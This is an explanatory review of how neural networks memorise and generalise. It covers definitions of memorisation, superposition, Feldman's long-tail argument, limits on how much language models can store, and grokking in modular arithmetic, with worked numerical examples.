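# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks, and their effect on hard reasoning

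## Memorisation, generalisation and single-feature neurons

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the right ones. Language models are neural networks trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. A trained network can reach a correct answer by retrieving something stored for that particular case, or by carrying out a computation that also works on other cases.

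One network might answer 42 + 58 by looking up 100 in a stored table of sums. Another might add digit by digit. It adds 2 and 8 to get 10, writes 0 and carries 1, then adds 4, 5 and 1 to get 10, which gives 100. Because both networks give the same answer, repeating the question can't distinguish them. They differ on a sum missing from the table, such as 43 + 58, where the digit-by-digit network answers 101 and the other has no entry to look up. This is why researchers hold back part of their data during training and test on it afterwards.

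Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, got the same small network both to generalise and to memorise. They wrote out all 16,384 sums of two numbers from 0 to 127 in binary, trained on 12,288 of them and kept 4,096 for testing. The network learned addition in fewer than 50 passes through the training data, and did almost as well on the unseen sums as on the ones it had trained on. Then they replaced every answer with a random string of digits, so that there was no rule to learn. After 1,000 passes the network got 87.8% of the training strings right, but its accuracy on unseen inputs had not risen. Although three quarters of all possible sums were in the training set, it would be hard to get the unseen sums right by blending the answers to similar ones, because changing a single input digit can flip all eight digits of the result.

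Larger models are harder to classify as memorising or generalising. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models and found that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a full table of answers or a single procedure. For 226 − 68, one unit that responds to subtraction results between 150 and 180 makes every answer in that range somewhat more likely. Other units respond to other patterns, and their combined effect favours 158. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on the inner workings of networks, traced how an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Together they yield 95. A memorised table can therefore be part of a procedure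 that handles sums the model has never seen.

### Three things called memorisation

Generalisation means giving correct answers on cases that were not in the training data. Memorisation means storing something specific to particular training examples, rather than a rule that covers new ones. Depending on the research tradition, what is stored may be verbatim text, the labels attached to examples, or facts.

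Verbatim memorisation is the most literal kind. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used the common test, which splits a training passage in two, gives the model the beginning, and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. One stricter variant, k-eidetic memorisation, counts a string as memorised only if it also occurs in at most k training examples (listed in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, 2025).

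A model can reproduce a passage exactly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by testing the language model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so predictability alone would produce about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes a long match much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

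A model can also memorise text that it rarely reproduces word for word. Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, based on a similar comparison with a later book by the same author. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

Label memorisation concerns networks that sort inputs into categories. A label is the category that the training data gives as the right answer, and a noisy label is a wrong one, whether it got there by mistake or researchers planted it for an experiment: "lorry" on a photograph of a cat, say. Everything else in the data points towards "cat", so a network can fit the wrong label only by memorising it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this by removal:

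mem(x) = P(correct on x | trained with x) − P(correct on x | trained without x)

"Correct" means agreeing with the label in the data, even if that label is wrong. Suppose networks trained with the mislabelled cat photograph answer "lorry" for it 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 2% of the time. The score is the difference, 0.93. An ordinary cat photograph might be classified correctly 99% of the time in both cases and score zero, because networks can classify it without having trained on it.

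Computing the formula directly would require retraining the network many times for each example left out, or millions of times for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained on random 70% subsets of the data, 2,000 times for the large image collection ImageNet. For any image, they could then compare the runs that included it with the runs that did not.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the removal test to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. They then compared how well models predicted a document's tokens with and without having trained on it. An announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. A templated notice about stock options scored 0.04, because the collection held many near-copies and removing one changed little. The two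 measures for text can therefore disagree. A passage that appears a thousand times online is easy for a model to recite but gets a low removal score. The removal definition remains in use, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it almost unchanged.

Answering from a stored fact can involve both memorisation and generalisation. A model that has read an article about cats' eyes can answer a newly worded question about why cats see well in the dark. The content came from training, but the model must have generalised to some extent to handle the new wording. To study this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a language model invent events and write articles about them in five styles, along with questions. They tested only on questions that the same model could not answer without seeing the article. Then they mixed the articles into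 the training data of other models and checked whether those models learned the answers.

The conditions that led to recitation did not always lead to usable facts. Bare lists of the invented facts improved the answers least, and varied articles did better. Storing a fact is therefore different from partly memorising a sentence.

Work on reasoning uses the term "memorisation" even more loosely. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean poor performance on questions unlike those in training. This defines memorisation by a symptom that can have different causes. A network can fail on an unfamiliar question because a stored answer interfered or because it never learned the method.

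### Neurons, features and superposition

These definitions don't specify where anything is located in the network. Describing location requires the concept of a neuron, the small unit from which networks are built. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the total through a simple function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron's output is called its activation.

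A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "concept". A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones, perhaps French text and tables of chemical data. In practice, whether a neuron counts as monosemantic depends on which features researchers tested. A neuron that distinguishes French from eight other languages may also respond to a feature that nobody tested.

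Polysemantic neurons are common, and one reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. A small model that Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied is enough to show the arithmetic. It squeezes a list of features x into a few neurons and then tries to recover the list:

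output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W holds the weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a constant, set to zero in this example. Suppose there are three features (French, computer code and legal text) but only two neurons, A and B, whose values may be negative. French has the weights (1, 0), code has (−0.5, 0.87) and legal text has (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, the network multiplies A and B by that feature's weights, adds the two products and applies ReLU.

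| Present in the input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Recovered (French, code, law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and code | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. With French alone, for example, the read-out for code is −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero. When two features occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel completely. Sharing neurons therefore does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. Neither neuron represents a single feature, since A changes with all three, and B rises for code and falls for law.

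A feature can also correspond to a single training example rather than a general property. Henighan and colleagues trained this kind of model with 10,000 possible features and two neurons. Given a large training set, it represented five of the features, arranged as a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. Given a small one, it arranged the individual training examples in a polygon instead. They call the first kind "generalizing features" and the second "data point features". The model is a toy, and they describe the theory of memorisation it suggests as naive. But it does show that whether a feature is tied to one training example is a separate question from whether it has a neuron to itself.

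Neurons seldom do much alone. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one computation. Researchers often look for circuits by ablation, which means removing or silencing a part to see what depends on it. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside their proposed arithmetic circuit with its average value, the model kept 96% of its performance on the sums they tested.

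A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test what information it contains. Maltoni and Ferrara's probes could read the answer to a sum reliably only from the middle layers onward. A known weakness of probes, which they also point out, is that information can be present without the network using it, so a successful probe usually needs an ablation to back it up.

### What makes a reasoning task hard

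Answering "What is the capital of the USA?" takes one stored fact, while working out (4 + 5) × 3 step by step requires an intermediate result, 9, that does not appear in the question. For the hypothesis, a hard reasoning task has several steps that depend on earlier results in this way, and an answer that the network cannot look up whole. Errors accumulate over these steps. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step answer is right only about 60% of the time.

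The steps can also be factual lookups. To name "the crush of the mentor of Adam", a model must first identify the mentor, an intermediate answer that researchers call the bridge entity. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought) can write down the bridge entity and read it back, while one that answers immediately has to keep track of it internally.

Novelty also matters. A model may have learned who Adam's mentor is and whom the mentor loves from training data that never puts the two facts together. Conversely, if the training data contains test questions or their answers, which is called contamination, a model may be able to recall the answer to a ten-step problem without working through the steps. The number of steps on paper therefore doesn't reliably show what a given network has to do. Questions also don't divide neatly into recall and reasoning. Hong and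 colleagues had the language model GPT-4o grade exam questions from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning), and treated scores near the middle as a sign that a question might need both.

How hard a task is for people is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is for models. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes well-known brainteasers that researchers made much simpler. One such puzzle might be a river crossing in which the boat now has room for everyone. A person who reads the new version carefully finds it trivial, but models often gave the answer to the original. Conversely, models can find a task easier than people do if they have memorised the material, and hardly anyone could recite an eighth of *The Da Vinci Code*.

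### The hypothesis as three claims

The hypothesis ties the behaviour of whole networks to the kind of neuron inside them. It grows out of a proposal by Wang, Di and colleagues in *Learning from Emergence* (2024) and their follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025), and it bundles together three claims:

1. Monosemantic neurons are a form of memorisation.
2. Monosemantic neurons help on simple tasks.
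3. Monosemantic neurons impair complex reasoning.

To show that a monosemantic neuron memorises, one has to specify whether it stores verbatim text, labels or facts, and then show that silencing it reduces the network's recall of those items more than its accuracy on new cases. Whether such neurons help on simple tasks is a separate question, which one can test by silencing them and comparing the effect with that of silencing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

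Impairment is the hardest of the three to establish. It requires an experiment that reduces the number of monosemantic neurons while holding network size and training data fixed, and finds that accuracy rises on problems with several dependent steps. Observing that networks which reason well have fewer of these neurons isn't enough, because those networks also tend to be larger and to have seen more data. Accuracy could rise or fail to rise in such an experiment whether or not the neurons store specific training examples.

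## Why memorising rare examples can raise accuracy

Memorising labels makes neural networks more accurate on some kinds of data. Statistics textbooks long taught that a model flexible enough to memorise its training data will predict badly on new data, because it fits accidental features of the training data along with the real patterns. That view, which resembles the newer idea that memorisation gets in the way of reasoning, turned out to describe neural networks poorly.

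### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) cast doubt on the textbook view in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. One of their networks, with 1.6 million weights, still got 100% of the training labels right. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, with a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy.

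None of this needed special tuning, and training took only a little longer than on real labels. Weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, stopped one type of network from fitting the random labels but not the others. The networks' success in fitting random labels counted against the popular explanation that they generalise because training confines them to simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that networks confined in that way should have failed on random labels. An inability to memorise therefore can't be what makes networks generalise on real data.

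A network that can memorise does not necessarily do so on real data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for a single pass through the data. With real images, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, which suggests that the easy ones share patterns the network picks up early. With random noise in place of the images, all examples were about equally hard.

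They then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the noise. So the network learned the shared patterns first, and memorising the noisy labels afterwards did lower accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, hindered memorisation of random labels without lowering accuracy on real ones.

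In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that most of the networks in the dropout comparison were still memorising many real labels. These networks fitted the real training labels almost perfectly but scored at most 78% on held-out images. Feldman showed that the average memorisation score, on the removal measure introduced earlier, equals the gap between training and test accuracy. A gap of 22 points therefore means an average score of about 0.22, so the results do not show that memorisation is unnecessary.

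### The long-tail argument

Feldman's explanation for why they do so runs as follows:

1. A category such as "bird" is a mixture of many kinds of picture, which differ in species, angle and lighting. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare. The rare ones form the "long tail".
2. A network often can't classify a rare kind correctly until it has trained on at least one example of it.
3. In any training set, many kinds appear exactly once.
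4. Some of these will turn up again in later data, while others are oddities that practically never recur. From one example, the network can't tell which is which.
5. A learner that refuses to fit single examples loses accuracy on the kinds that do recur. A learner that fits them all stores the oddities too, which does it almost no harm.

Suppose a network trains on 1,000 photographs to classify insects as pests or harmless. Suppose also that knowing whether one kind of insect is a pest doesn't help it classify another, so it is right half the time on kinds it hasn't seen.

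| Kind of insect | Share of all photographs | Frequency of each kind | Kinds seen exactly once in training | Test accuracy gained by fitting those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 common kinds | 60% | 3 in 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 uncommon kinds | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | about 74 | 3.7 points |
| 200,000 oddities | 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 200 | 0.01 points |

Nearly three quarters of the single examples are oddities and teach the network nothing useful. But each of the 74 uncommon kinds makes up a thousandth of future photographs, and fitting its one example raises accuracy on it from 50% to 100%. Together they add 3.7 points. Feldman's general result has the same form:

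extra error ≥ τ × (number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average future frequency of a kind that appeared once in training, about 0.00027 in the insect example. A learner that guesses on all 274 single examples gets 137 wrong, and 137 × 0.00027 is again 3.7%.

For a more realistic case, Feldman used 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. In a ten-category problem where even the best learner has an error rate of about 15%, a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

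The argument depends on the middle row of the table, the kinds of example that are rare but likely to recur. Without them, a model that didn't fit single examples would lose almost no accuracy, however many odd examples the data contained.

Memorising can also help when some labels are wrong. If 10% of the examples that are the only ones of their kind are mislabelled, fitting them all still raises accuracy by about 3 points, because each label is more likely right than wrong. Memorising a mislabelled photograph of a common insect can only hurt, because the training set has about 30 photographs of that insect and the others show what the label should be. This may be why fitting noise lowered accuracy for Arpit and colleagues, who assigned random labels to common and rare images alike.

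The argument also assumes that fitting one example changes the network's answers on others of the same kind, since no photograph recurs exactly. Feldman proved that this holds for certain linear classifiers and thought it likely for deep networks.

### Removing the memorised images

Feldman and Zhang checked that assumption on real images. They used the same networks from which they had calculated the memorisation scores to estimate each training image's "influence", meaning how much it raised accuracy on each test image.

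In ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference looks small partly because a random third of the data includes about a third of the memorised images.

A narrower test on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, gave a clearer result. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. Removing the training images in those pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72.14% to 45.38%. Most of these test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts.

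Some of the benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. High-influence pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, although more than 80% of the pairs fell below that level. Most memorised labels had no detectable benefit. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, and at most one in 18 of them belonged to a high-influence pair. This is consistent with Feldman's argument, because a learner can't tell in advance which examples will be useful.

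The researchers also retrained only the last layer of the network on each subset. The number of images scoring above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38, so most of the memorising takes place in earlier layers. This experiment didn't test whether it takes place in specialised neurons.

Evidence from text is more limited. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites those results as support for the theory, but warns that memorising may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

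### Memorising without harm

Sometimes a model fits its training data exactly, errors included, and still predicts new cases well. Researchers call this benign overfitting. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes such a model as following the general trend except near the examples it has memorised.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted features. Suppose each example has a few features that determine the answer, plus 10,000 irrelevant ones that are randomly +0.01 or −0.01. Together, the irrelevant features identify each example like a fingerprint. If the recorded answer for one training example is too high by 5, the model can store that error by putting a small weight on each feature in its fingerprint. A new example's fingerprint overlaps with this one only by chance, by around 1%, so its prediction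 shifts by about 0.05. If 100 training examples all have errors of that size, the shifts partly cancel and come to about 0.5. With only 100 irrelevant features, they would come to 5 or more, which is too large for the overfitting to be benign.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) worked out when this happens. In one family of cases, the irrelevant directions must far outnumber the training examples, while their combined variance stays small compared with the number of examples. If the variance were larger, the model would also use these directions to fit the real pattern. But *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) showed that overfitting in regression is generally not benign when the true relationship isn't linear. Outside linear regression, theorists understand much less, even about simple linear classifiers, according to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the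 Ridge Regression Solution* (2025). For deep networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), for example, Du, Mondorf and colleagues found that small language models learned addition despite a few wrong answers in their training data.

Theorists have proved that overfitting is harmless on some problems, but only the long-tail argument gives a reason to memorise. Feldman points out that on those problems, methods that don't fit the noise do at least as well.

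### How much a language model can store

In the insect example, storing 200 useless oddities did no harm, but a language model has limited capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no pattern to generalise from, and calculating how much the models' help shortened an encoding of the strings. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, however many strings they added. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per weight using a different method.

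If the figure of 3.6 bits per weight holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. In their experiments, models trained on real text stored details of individual passages until they ran out of room. On the larger datasets, predictions on unseen text began to improve only after that point. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that a full model has to save space by storing what passages have in common.

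This finding is compatible with Feldman's conclusion, even though here a shortage of room for memorising goes with better generalisation. A model short of space benefits most from learning patterns that many passages share, which leaves only the remaining space for rare cases. But each useless memory then takes up space that the model could have used for something useful, and Feldman's calculation doesn't account for this.

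Feldman's argument is about kinds of example that occur once in the training data, and the text that language models recite verbatim is mostly not of this sort. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that recitation increases with larger models, longer prompts and more repetitions of a text in the training data.

Reducing verbatim memorisation also seems to have little effect on accuracy. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that flags the passages a model is likely to memorise during fine-tuning (further training on new text). Removing the top 10% of flagged passages cut memorisation by 41–50% on two text collections and almost entirely on three others, while removing a random 10% changed it by 7% or less. Accuracy on each benchmark changed by at most 1.7 points. This limits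 the case for memorising, but it doesn't directly test Feldman's theory, because the models had already learned most of what they knew before fine-tuning, and general benchmarks may contain few questions about the rare material removed.

### Problems with several steps

Feldman's gain depends on a memorised kind of example coming up again, and whole multi-step problems seldom do. Suppose a question combines two facts, each with 1,000 equally likely possibilities. Each of the million combinations is so rare that its answer, like an oddity in the insect table, is hardly worth storing. But each single fact appears in one question in a thousand, so it is worth storing if the network can combine it with others. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) likewise reports that language models rely more on generalisation in reasoning tasks, where they tend to produce new output.

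Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, tested whether networks can combine items they have seen only once. They trained networks to add up the numbers represented by three images. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar written characters, each assigned a value and shown in only one training example. The test cases included two of these characters, whereas no training example included more than one.

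A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss (a measure of error) of 0.18. With strong weight decay, which kept it from fitting the training data as closely, its loss rose to 2.87. Two similar designs also did worse with weight decay. But a network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without weight decay, even though it had fitted the training data. Memorising the characters helped only when the network's design already split the problem into parts. Weight decay may also increase the loss in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of memorisation.

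Adding three values is also very different from a long chain of reasoning, because no value depends on an earlier result. Zhou and colleagues proved a related result for linear models, in which the limit on the error grows with the number of items in a test case that appeared only once in training. They add that memorising can reduce accuracy when rare items are mislabelled. A character stored with the wrong value would introduce an error into every sum that includes it.

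## Grokking: from stored answers to a general rule

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, strong weight decay increased the networks' errors. When a single rule covers all the data, weight decay can instead help a network replace stored answers with the rule. Sometimes this happens long after the network has fitted its training data, a delay researchers call grokking. Most grokking experiments use arithmetic, and the networks memorise labels, which are the answers to particular sums. The tasks are simple enough for researchers to work out which neurons compute the rule and which store answers, so they can test directly whether specialised neurons are the ones that memorise.

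### The original finding

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the network design behind most language models, to fill in tables of modular arithmetic. Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, the only numbers are 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 is 2, the remainder after dividing 9 by 7. Division undoes multiplication. Because 2 × 5 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3, dividing 3 by 5 gives 2.

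Their best-known run used division modulo 97, a table with 9,312 entries. They trained a network on a random half of the entries and tested it on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. Within 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), the network got nearly all the training entries right. It showed very little sign of generalising to the unseen entries until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right.

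The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On another table, which showed the results of combining rearrangements of five objects, training on 25–30% of the entries was enough for the network to generalise, but each 1% of data removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose almost together. The network failed to learn some rules. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training entries, even when given 95% of the table.

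Of the changes to training that were tested, weight decay helped most. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the others. But the million-step run used no weight decay, in order to show how late generalisation can begin.

### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network does once it has grokked (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon fitted the training sums, but took around 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the others right.

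The finished network places the numbers around a circle and adds by turning. Each number n gets an angle, w × n, where w is a whole number of full turns divided by 113. After 113 steps the angle is back where it started, so the wrapping around takes care of itself. The number of full turns is called the frequency, because the cosine of the angle traces a wave that repeats that many times. To add a and b, the network goes through four steps:

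1. It converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. It multiplies and combines these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

   sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

3. It scores every possible answer c by turning back through the angle of c:

   cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc

4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

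A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the right answer gets the top score at every frequency.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 at a frequency of 1, where each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The number 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. So:

cos w(5+4) = (−0.223 × −0.901) − (−0.975 × −0.434) = 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222

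sin w(5+4) = (−0.975 × −0.901) + (−0.223 × −0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

Apart from rounding, these are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. Scoring all seven answers at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 gives:

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
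| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

At frequency 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to the right one. Modulo 113, the neighbours would score 0.998, so combining several frequencies helps because they favour different wrong answers. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

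A network that adds like this can answer 5 + 4 without having trained on it, because it has learned the position of each number from other sums containing that number.

Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing every frequency except those five cut its loss by 70%. The rule runs mostly on neurons that each specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation, and replacing those activations with values from the wave formula did not change the network's accuracy.

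### The gradual change behind the sudden jump

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track how much the network had relied on them at each stage of training. Restricted loss is the error when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rule improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when those five are removed. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and mostly survive the removal, so excluded loss stays low while the network depends on memorisation.

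| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network's answers to the training sums came to depend on the waves, although this did not show in its training or test accuracy. The rule was in place well before the jump in test accuracy, which came during cleanup, as weight decay removed the memorised labels. Those labels had presumably been distorting the answers to unseen sums, so in this network memorisation interfered with a general rule for thousands of passes. However, a single sum is not a hard reasoning task, and the neurons that specialised in one frequency were part of the rule.

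*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that weight decay pushes each neuron closer to specialising in a single frequency, and that test loss drops sharply as this happens.

Restricted and excluded loss could not have predicted the jump, because computing them requires knowing the finished circuit. This is typical of such progress measures, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

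### Why weight decay favours the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason why the rule eventually wins. With weight decay, training tries to minimise:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights)

Here α sets the strength of the weight decay. A network that already gets every training answer right can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but that usually takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it reaches high confidence with small weights. If two circuits in a network both fit the training data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

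Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each new sum needs its own stored answer. The general rule already covers the new sum, so it needs no extra weight. In the online discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry describe this as reuse, because a general circuit uses the same weights for many examples, while memorising uses separate weight for each one.

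Suppose that, to reach a certain confidence, the rule needs 150 units of squared weight and a lookup table needs 0.1 units per training sum. With 1,000 sums, the table needs 100 units, less than the rule. With 3,000 sums, it needs 300, more than the rule. The two need the same amount at 1,500 sums, the critical dataset size. For real networks learning addition modulo 113, Varma and colleagues put the critical size somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 possible sums.

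Efficiency alone would not delay generalisation. In a simulation, Varma and colleagues gave a model two ready-made tables of answers, one correct on every input and the other only on the training inputs, and let training adjust how strongly each counted. Grokking occurred when the fully correct table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. When both strengthened at the same speed, test loss fell immediately, and when the fully correct table was less efficient, test loss never fell.

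They then tested the theory on transformers. They trained some on random labels to get networks that only memorised. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, whereas networks that had learned the rule did not. The results varied a lot between runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that used the rule.

The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse, which the researchers called ungrokking. They took networks with perfect test accuracy and continued training them on only part of the same data. When that part was smaller than a certain size, test accuracy fell almost to zero, even though no new or contradictory examples were added. The drop came at the same size regardless of how strong the weight decay was, as the theory predicts. Stronger weight decay makes efficiency matter more, but it doesn't change which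 circuit is more efficient. They found the same pattern on other arithmetic tasks.

When the training set is close to the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums to look for this "semi-grokking". At least six ended with partial accuracy on unseen sums, and their main example reached 83%. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking, because the theory allowed for a mixture but did not require one, and the researchers suspected that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

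### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues said the biggest limitation of their explanation was its dependence on weight decay, since Power and colleagues had already observed grokking without it. They suggested that training may favour small weights to some extent even without weight decay, which would explain why grokking can still happen, but more slowly.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how much weight decay matters. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting). In the online discussion, Dmitry called the need for explicit regularisation a "persistent myth" and reported many networks that learned modular addition without it. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as grokking. Dmitry includes any sudden generalisation, and in most of those networks it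 happened before they had fitted even half of the training data.

Grokking also depends on the size of the weights at the start of training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced grokking to differences in how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. They used this to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally appear, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that groks without weight decay. The model can learn the useful feature nearly perfectly and still do badly on the test, because what it learned from irrelevant features still affects its answers. A late rise in test accuracy therefore doesn't always mean that a network was slow to find the rule.

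Stronger weight decay generally makes networks generalise sooner. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) analysed 297 grokked runs and found that doubling weight decay brought generalisation about 36% sooner, although the share of the data used for training had a steeper effect. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) concluded that transformers appear to grok more slowly than simpler networks mostly because researchers trained the two with different optimisers and regularisation.

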